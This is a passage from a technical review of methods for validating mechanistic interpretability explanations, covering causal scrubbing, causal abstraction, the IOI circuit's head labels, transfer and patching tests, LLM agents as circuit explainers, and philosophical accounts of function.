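A third Redwood experiment did test the information, using a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Under the initial hypothesis, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and another checks that none closes before it opens. The researchers swapped each head's output between strings with the same result on its supposed check, and recovered 88% of the loss. The two counting heads also respond to whether the first parenthesis is an opening one, and adding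 this condition raised the score to 93%. The researchers could not have inferred from the 88% alone that a condition was missing, because a wrong description can score well if it nearly always agrees with the right one.

### False hypotheses that pass

Scrubbing cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that give a part of the model the same input-output mapping. For positive numbers, 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ exactly when x₀ > x₁. A model might compute both reciprocals and compare them, but a hypothesis with the single node "x₀ > x₁" would still pass perfectly. A node labelled "sorts the list" would also pass, whichever sorting method the model uses. A researcher can rule out some methods by splitting the node into steps. If the hypothesis specified the stages of quicksort but the model used mergesort, scrubbing would interfere with the model's real intermediate results, and performance should fall.

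A hypothesis can also pass scrubbing when it gets the mapping wrong. Suppose a model should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but it outputs the first bit instead, which is right on two of the four possible inputs. A researcher proposes that it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing then randomises the first bit, which changes which inputs the model gets right but leaves its average accuracy at one half, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Checking the loss on each input separately would reveal the error.

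In an example from Chan and colleagues, a false hypothesis makes the model look better than it is. The model has to guess one bit of a hash, a scrambled code that it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for 0 points, so it averages 0.25 overall. Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing can then replace a hard input whose answer is 1 with an easy input on which the model guesses 1. Half of the hard cases become correct answers worth 10 points, and the average rises to about 2.6.

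Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They suggest letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the predicted score changes. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. This rules out swaps between easy and hard inputs, and the score returns to 0.25. The scheme is incomplete because they don't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model in incompatible ways.

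Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the scrubbing proposal and the IOI study, replied to researchers who had documented such failures. He regrets presenting scrubbing as a test of hypotheses and prefers to call it a way to compute one strong prediction of a hypothesis. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps will leave average performance unchanged. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, which may still be wrong even if the prediction holds. On this view, a researcher could equally well look for the permitted swaps that lower performance the most.

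### Causal abstraction

Scrubbing uses swaps that should not change the answer, but researchers can also make swaps that should change it and check that it changes as the algorithm predicts. This is the basis of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability research, meant to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

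An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as intervening on the algorithm:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

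The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. For example, an algorithm for IOI might have one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. The algorithm then outputs the name in the other position. To test this algorithm, the researcher runs the network on a source sentence, copies the activations that supposedly hold the variable, and pastes them into a run on a base sentence.

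| Base sentence | Source sentence | Repeated name in the source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John… John gave a drink to | Alice and Bob… Bob gave a drink to | Second | Mary |
| Mary and John… John gave a drink to | Alice and Bob… Alice gave a drink to | First | John |

In the second row, the network should give an answer that is wrong for the base sentence and does not appear in the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

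*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction, a stricter notion, divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the remaining network variables. The translation τ must compute each of the algorithm's variables from its own block alone.

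Networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other purposes. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back to activations. Distributed alignment search learns the map by adjusting it until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The original version of this method only allows maps that rotate the activation space.

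### The trouble with flexible maps

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, researchers can align any algorithm with any network under five assumptions:

- The number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Each layer's activations retain enough information to identify the input.
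- Each layer has some possible state that leads to each output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can infer the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and put the network in a state that produces that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

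Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested the one-variable IOI algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using non-linear maps built from small invertible neural networks. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task in training. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, with their parameters still random. An untrained model has not learned to do anything with names, so its perfect score cannot be evidence that it implements the algorithm.

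The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored close to 100% throughout training, even before that step. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues could not turn it into a formal justification. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of it.

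One reply is that the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. In the main experiments, the maps generalised to held-out sentences, so an ordinary test set is not enough to rule out spurious alignments. But in an additional IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and its accuracy was low. A researcher can therefore screen out some spurious alignments by holding out names as well as sentences.

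Another reply is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as part of the larger question of which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when mapping brain activity onto models, and they disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. The paper cites non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. If such cases are rare, requiring linear maps would miss few causal variables in these models.

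Linear maps can still mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and also encodes the subject's gender. We can reduce its state to two numbers: g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and n, which makes the verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both, and g does not affect the verb. We can also describe the same state with new coordinates, u = g and w = n − g.

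| State | u | w | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | is |
| "Man" sentence with u from the "woman" sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

The model continues both real sentences with "is". Copying u changes the verb to "are", although neither sentence had a positive n and the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The map has linked a direction that controls the output to one that only distinguishes the inputs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a link if the two directions separate the inputs and outputs clearly enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

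They found the gender-to-number feature in Pythia-1B using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also studied a more plausible algorithm, in which Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Swapping the supposed carry variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable with the model, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

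To test whether the model uses the two dimensions the map had picked out, Sutter and colleagues erased them. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The two dimensions were therefore sufficient to control the answer but hardly necessary for it. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage, so they also mapped what the model outputs at each point in the two-dimensional space. For the carry variable, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

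### Comparing every step

Interchange accuracy compares only final outputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also compare intermediate results in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. For each step, they require a function α that decodes activations into the explanation's symbols and a function γ that encodes symbols as activations. For the IOI algorithm, α might decode the activations after the second step as a list containing only "Mary", and γ would turn that list back into a vector. These functions make explicit which vectors count as "John removed".

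An explanation must then satisfy four axioms at every step i, each with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The decoded activations after step i match the result of running the explanation's first i steps |
| Component equivalence | Decoding the activations before step i and applying the explanation's version of that step gives the decoded activations after it |
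| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first i steps with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged |
| Component replaceability | Replacing only step i leaves the final output unchanged |

The prefix axioms are there because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 10% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the whole explanation is wrong on every input. To estimate ε, researchers count the violations on a test set and compute a confidence interval.

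Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to two small transformers. One performs modular addition, and an earlier study had already explained how it does so. That study offered evidence similar to the two component axioms but nothing like the prefix axioms. The other transformer solves 2-SAT problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula such as "(a or b) and (not b or c)". Palumbo and colleagues trained it on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it reached 99.76% accuracy. By their account, its first layer parses the formula into clauses and its second tries the possible assignments, of which there are at most 32. They report that both explanations satisfy the axioms.

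They regard the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms also let the researcher choose α and γ. If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated α could compute the expected symbol itself, which is also a problem with flexible alignment maps.

### Statistical guarantees and tests of the metrics

Researchers usually report these scores as single numbers, often after watching the results come in and deciding when to stop. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The researcher first has to specify the inputs, the interventions and a score between 0 and 1. For IOI, Asiaee copied a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one and measured how much of the logit difference returned:

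(patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

Circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all scored between 0.959 and 0.972. Just 110 samples were enough to establish with 95% confidence that even the smallest, which consists of Name Mover Heads, scores at least 0.90. This precise result supports only a modest claim, because the Name Movers' activations from the normal prompt already contain the right name, so restoring them bypasses the steps that find and reject the repeated name. Asiaee also counts any score above 1 as 1, which hides cases where a circuit overshoots.

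The choice of interventions can matter more than the sample size. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped parts of its hidden state between images. The best simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee stresses that the guarantees apply to the estimate of a score, not to whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

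In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested how well more than thirty scores detect wrong explanations. They used ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas of simulated particles, a predator-prey model, a compiled Tracr transformer and the MOS 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording had studied. For each system, they also constructed explanations with known errors. Scores based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or the information in internal states did not reliably distinguish correct explanations from wrong ones. Causal scores did best, but only some of them detected every error.

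In six further experiments, each with a subtle error, interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the errors. Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error, which detected all six. It averages the difference between the explanation's variables and the translated state of the system over many random interventions, including interventions on several variables at once. It also disturbs the parts the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if they are irrelevant. Versions without this last check missed two of the six errors.

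About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations, but rarer errors take proportionally more tests to find. If an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The causal abstraction error is also calculated for a given translation between system and explanation, so a wrong explanation can still pass if the translation is complicated enough.

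## Establishing what a component does

Interchange tests often treat several attention heads as one step, so they can support a claim about the model's algorithm without establishing what any single head does. A full claim about a head's role, such as the one behind the label "Name Mover", covers what makes the head attend to a position, what it writes when it does, and how later parts of the model use the result. Evidence for one of these doesn't establish the other two.

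### How the Name Movers earned their label

The Name Mover Heads have the best-supported label in the IOI circuit. Path patching showed that they act on the logits directly rather than through later heads, and on average they place 0.59 of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the heads copy what they attend to by comparing each head's attention to a name with how far its output pointed towards that name's logit. Across 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81.

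They also examined the weights of the three Name Mover heads. For each head, they took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. This shows what the head would write if it attended only to that name. For all three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Without that baseline, the 95% would be hard to interpret, since any head might copy some information about the token it attends to.

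The Negative Name Mover Heads pass the same tests with the sign reversed. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of these heads' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. This result supports the claim that the heads lower the score of the name they attend to, but not the guess about why a model would learn to do so.

### Two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads

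The four S-Inhibition Heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the connections from these heads to the Name Movers' queries, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John", as the label "S-Inhibition" implies. The heads pass on both the name ("avoid John") and its position ("avoid the second name"), but the two signals can't be separated using ordinary IOI sentences, because both lead to the same answer.

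Wang and colleagues therefore built sentences in which the signals conflict, and copied the four heads' outputs from these into runs on the original sentences. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sources would look like this:

| Source of the heads' output | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John… John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
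| Alice and Bob… Bob | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary… Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary… John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob… Alice | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 |
| Mary and John… Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

The results roughly fit a sum of two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here position and name are each 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and name is 0 if unrelated. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. Position has more than twice the effect of the name, and inverting position alone makes the model prefer "John".

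The experiment did not establish what "position" means. Adding text before the sentence hardly changed the result (3.56 before patching and 3.57 after), so the signal isn't the token's absolute position in the text. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, but did not confirm this.

### Labels with missing checks

The S-Inhibition Heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get the position signal from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues patched the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads at the same time, using their outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in the other position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These results are good evidence that the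 two classes jointly supply the position signal, but they don't show how either class produces it.

The evidence for individual heads comes mainly from sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend strongly to the earlier copy of the current token. Head 0.10 does not, but it does attend to earlier copies of names. Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the earlier copy and raise that token's score, as the standard account predicts. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear attention patterns, and 5.8 places less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after the first "John".

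Wang and colleagues list several checks that they omitted for lack of time:

- whether the Duplicate Token Heads' query and key weights detect matching tokens
- whether these heads' value and output weights copy information about position
- whether the Induction Heads' weights confirm that they copy tokens and depend on the Previous Token Heads

They also did not investigate how the Induction Heads come to supply a position signal here. On this evidence, the seven labels differ considerably in how well they are supported:

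| Label | Support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Strong | Whether the heads copy only names |
| Negative Name Mover | Strong for what they do | Why the model lowers the right name's score |
| S-Inhibition | Strong for their effect on attention | Why they attend to the second "John", and what the position signal is |
| Previous Token | Moderate | What information they copy |
| Duplicate Token | Moderate for 0.1 and 3.0, weaker for 0.10 | Both weight checks |
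| Induction | Moderate for 5.5 and 6.9, weaker for 5.8 and 5.9 | How they produce a position signal |
| Backup Name Mover | Weak as a single role | The eight heads behave in four different ways |

### Moving a computation to another prompt

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how much the usual evidence for a component's role can establish. The study separates four kinds of evidence in three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, and Mistral-7B) on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and times.

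| Evidence | Experiment | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero | The head matters for these prompts |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to identify the task from the head's output | The information is there, whether or not the model uses it |
| Same-prompt repair | Zero the head, then restore its original output at some token positions | Where in the text the model needs the head |
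| Cross-prompt transfer | Copy the head's output from, say, an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The output carries the choice of operation |

Quirke looked for sets of five attention heads whose removal damaged one kind of question more than the others. There was a cleanly selective set in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, which included a factual control task. A classifier using these heads' outputs could distinguish the tasks with 76% to 93% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks as well or better, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the selected heads have a special role.

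For the transfer test, Quirke ran several matched controls. Some copied activations from a prompt with the same operation but different details, or from one with the same answer but a different operation. Others made a random change of the same size or patched the prompt's own activations back in. To count as transfer, a patch had to beat the controls and change which answer the model ranked first.

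Qwen's handling of clock times shows why the controls matter. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less likely. On any other task, the ablation lowered it by at most 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's original output at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating that head, compared with only 6% at answer positions. By the first three tests, the head looks like a good candidate for representing which operation the prompt requires.

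Quirke then copied the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the log probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338. Unrelated distractor answers also became more likely, so the patch had carried over general information about the source prompt rather than addition in particular.

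Seven other heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions also failed to transfer. Five had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way, and the other two had no more effect than the controls. In a separate experiment, Quirke found a direction in Qwen that separated plus from minus in problems such as (a ± b) × c. Adding this direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials from plus to minus and 32 from minus to plus, though in one of these two sets it barely affected the model.

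The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task. The method may also have missed a transferable operation if there was one. In one positive control, Quirke injected a known task representation into a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same representation had no effect on a prompt that asked for the opposite task, which is closer to the main experiment.

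The other positive control used a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact representation of the operation, and the intervention overrode it 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs were inconclusive. Neither positive control involved moving an attention head's output in a large model, so Quirke does not conclude that the large models lack a transferable representation of the operation.

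### When transfer is a fair test

A failed transfer counts against a proposed role only if the role implies that something should transfer. If head 9.9 is a Name Mover, inserting its output from a sentence about Alice into the one about Mary should raise the score of "Alice". It should not make another head start copying names, because the ability to copy lies in 9.9's weights, so the absence of that effect doesn't count against the label.

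The label "S-Inhibition Heads", by contrast, implies that the heads' output carries a signal that should work in other sentences. The experiment that separated the two signals already tested this, with a matched control. Replacing the heads' output with their output from a sentence about two other people gave a logit difference of 2.45 when the repeated name was in the same position, and −1.96 when it was in the other position. The position signal therefore passes a test much like the one that Quirke's heads failed.

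The leading head in the clock example is in Qwen's first layer, where it can read only the prompt's tokens and their positions. A head there might well give later layers information they need about words such as "before" and "after", without representing an operation itself. This head's failure to transfer addition rules out the claim that it represents the operation, but it could still provide that information. Quirke similarly suggests that such heads may help maintain information about the prompt, but offers this as an interpretation of particular cases rather than a general class of head.

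### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A successful transfer can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x and comes entirely from h₃. The value h₁ is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, while h₂ is dormant because the output depends on it but it is always 0.

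Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in h₁ between the two runs to switch on h₂, a pathway that the network never uses. Patching h₃ would also give 5, so the direction can wrongly appear to carry x. The parasite features found in later work on causal abstraction link two directions in a similar way.

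Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in IOI. They searched for the position signal in the layer 8 MLP. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, but it seemed to contribute little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons and writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected. They trained one direction in the MLP's activation space and another in the residual stream to change the model's answer when patched, then removed the disconnected part of each.

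| What they patched | Share of logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A share above 100% means that the model now scores the repeated name higher on average. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part, but the MLP direction loses most of it. Patching the whole MLP should transfer any position signal it contains, yet doing so doesn't shift the output toward the repeated name at all. The MLP might contain two position signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because similar directions probably exist in every MLP layer between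 two communicating components.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who developed the search method reject the word "illusion". They argue that even h₃ in the toy network would fail the test. Without its disconnected part, the h₃ direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5.

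That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, whereas Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length one. Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) rescaled to length one gives 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, so the test can't distinguish it from h₃ in this network. In GPT-2, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the residual stream direction.

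Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction isn't spurious just because part of it is disconnected. They also count a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, as when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if patching it halves the logit difference, even if that alone can't flip the answer.

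The choice of measure also affects what we can say about individual heads. Wu and colleagues searched for the position signal in IOI and flipped 48% of answers using the combined output of the heads in layer 8. Using any one of those heads alone flipped none, and using the two S-Inhibition Heads in the layer, 8.6 and 8.10, together flipped less than 20%. But leaving either of these two out of the full set lowered the flip rate more than leaving out any other head. They may well be the main sources of the signal in that layer, but the evidence for the role is stronger for a group of heads than for either one alone.

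### Features inside heads

A label for a whole attention head can miss what information the head passes on. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoder features to study the position signal in IOI. They ablated features in the output of attention layer 5 one at a time and found only three that lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. All three respond to a repeated name, and which of them are active depends on whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

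This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the name was on. The researchers tested this without the autoencoders, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with new names and extra text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved about 93% of the logit difference, measured relative to zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on "and", which no one had noticed when studying whole heads.

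The features also complicate the name "S-Inhibition". The signal makes a Name Mover attend less to the repeated name's position when that name comes after "and", but makes it attend more to the other name when the repeated name comes before "and". The heads are therefore partly promoting "Mary" as well as suppressing "John". Inserting the autoencoders in layers 0, 7 and 8 damaged the model's performance, so they were too inaccurate there to describe the whole circuit this way.

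Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, obtain finer units from the weights themselves. Before softmax and scaling, a head's attention score between positions i and j is, up to bias terms,

Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and the numbers σₖ and directions uₖ and vₖ come from a singular value decomposition of the head's combined query and key weights. GPT-2 small has 64 terms per head. Franco and Crovella discard the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer remain, and often only two or three. They then look for earlier heads that wrote in the remaining directions, which lets them trace connections through the IOI circuit in a single run, without ablating anything. They did not include MLPs, and they traced a head only when it placed more than half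 its attention on one token.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write each attention score as a sum of interactions between pairs of features, one at the position a head attends from and one at the position it attends to. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, certain heads attend to "1945" partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer.

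Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with the word "Aunt". Some heads attend to "Sally" because of features for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features only in these heads' attention computation, the model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate, as they do in IOI. Their method explains a head's score for one position at a time, so it doesn't automatically show why the head attended to that position rather than others.

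Kamath and colleagues say their labels describe what a head does on the prompt they studied. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined heads from the same model on a wide range of text. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring line width, also links the parts of split words and the two tokens of years such as 1776. It attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a range the researchers found by trying every year, not by looking at the features. The multiple-choice head seems to have a broader function, helping the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text. Luger and colleagues say they can't properly validate this description because it isn't precise enough to test against every example.

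A description of a component's role can also be precise but incomplete. Luger and colleagues found an attention head that responds to sentences claiming that five cities are all in one country. It attends from the country to the city that doesn't belong. In 98% of 185 such sentences, the foreign city got more attention than any other city. The head's weights are consistent with this behavior. A country's query vector points away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. But many of the head's strongest responses in ordinary text don't clearly fit the pattern, so the researchers think they have found only part of what it does.

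### Language models as circuit explainers

Proposing and testing roles by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to language model agents. IOI is a poor test of these agents because its heads and labels are already published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to describe the circuit without running any experiments, and it listed the exact heads and their functions. An agent could therefore appear to discover the labels when it had only memorized them.

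*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) left out IOI for this reason. The researchers used 84 small transformers built to implement known programs. These had 163 components whose roles the researchers could work out from the program code. An agent received the circuit and some examples, observed each component, proposed a role and wrote code to test it. It then assigned the component to one of five broad categories and described the circuit's task.

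| Model behind the agent | Correct categories | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Choosing the most common category every time would have been right for 44% of components. The agents did less well at describing each component's specific job, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, but the models were weaker at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half its code failed to run. Claude's experiments were less complete, though its code usually ran. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

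An agent can give a correct answer without testing it. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed steps. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

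Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Human judges rated eight of Claude's role descriptions correct and two partly correct, while GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini had one correct and seven wrong, often because its descriptions treated a component whose output correlated with the answer as helping to produce it.

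## Whether a component's job must be rich in meaning

Duplicate Token Head 3.0 attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. It does this for "John", but also for repeated tokens in meaningless random strings. Can a job this simple help explain how a model completes a sentence about giving?

On a demanding view, a component explains a behaviour only if it computes something meaningful at the level of the task, such as who is giving and who is receiving. Most of the IOI circuit would not count as explanatory on this view, since its heads match tokens, attend to the previous position or pass on a location. A minimal view requires only that the component be necessary and do a job that people can understand, consistently wherever the claim applies.

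### Two accounts of function

Both views depend on what it means for a part to have a job, or function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a function as a contribution to something the whole system can do. The function of part x in system s is to do φ, relative to an analysis of how s is able to do ψ, if:

1. x is able to do φ in s, and
2. the analysis adequately explains how s does ψ, partly by citing x's ability to do φ.

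The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. The heart also makes a sound, but the sound doesn't help explain circulation. If an assembly line makes several products, a worker can have a different function in making each one.

Cummins's account fits the Induction Heads well because it allows two descriptions of their function to be true. They raise the score of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which helps explain how the model continues repeated text, and they indicate where "John" first appeared, which helps explain how it performs IOI.

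The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a rival account, on which a part's function is the effect it was selected for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates this with whiskers, which cats have because whiskered cats reproduced more. Because a part's function depends on its history rather than on what it does now, a device can have a function that it fails to perform, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains in discussing Millikan.

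*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this account to language models. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction error, so the function of a set of weights is its role in reducing that error. The analogy with evolution is loose, because a network in training doesn't reproduce. But applying the account to networks avoids one of Cummins's objections to explaining organs by their usefulness. He argues that an animal's genes determine which organs it has, and that the animal's success doesn't change its genes. Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors, so a head's early effects on the predictions are among the causes of its later form.

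Selected functions can also change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, and its makers added colours and moulds after children started playing with it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) uses this example to argue that further training can give a language model new functions. Fine-tuning could also give a single head a new function.

*Making AI Intelligible* also reports two standard objections to the selected-effect account. One is that a creature with no evolutionary history would have no functions. Transformers compiled with Tracr similarly have no training history, yet researchers know exactly what each part does. The other, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, selection can't determine whether an animal's visual system is for detecting flies or small, dark flying things. Likewise, if a head copied only names throughout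 training, its history would not determine whether its function was to copy names or to copy any token it attended to.

*Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993) falls between the two accounts. It agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly explains what a system can do now, but argues that a historical condition on functions could solve some remaining problems. The choice of account affects what evidence researchers need, because they can test a claim about a causal role on the finished network, but a claim about selection requires evidence from training.

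### The backup heads on each account

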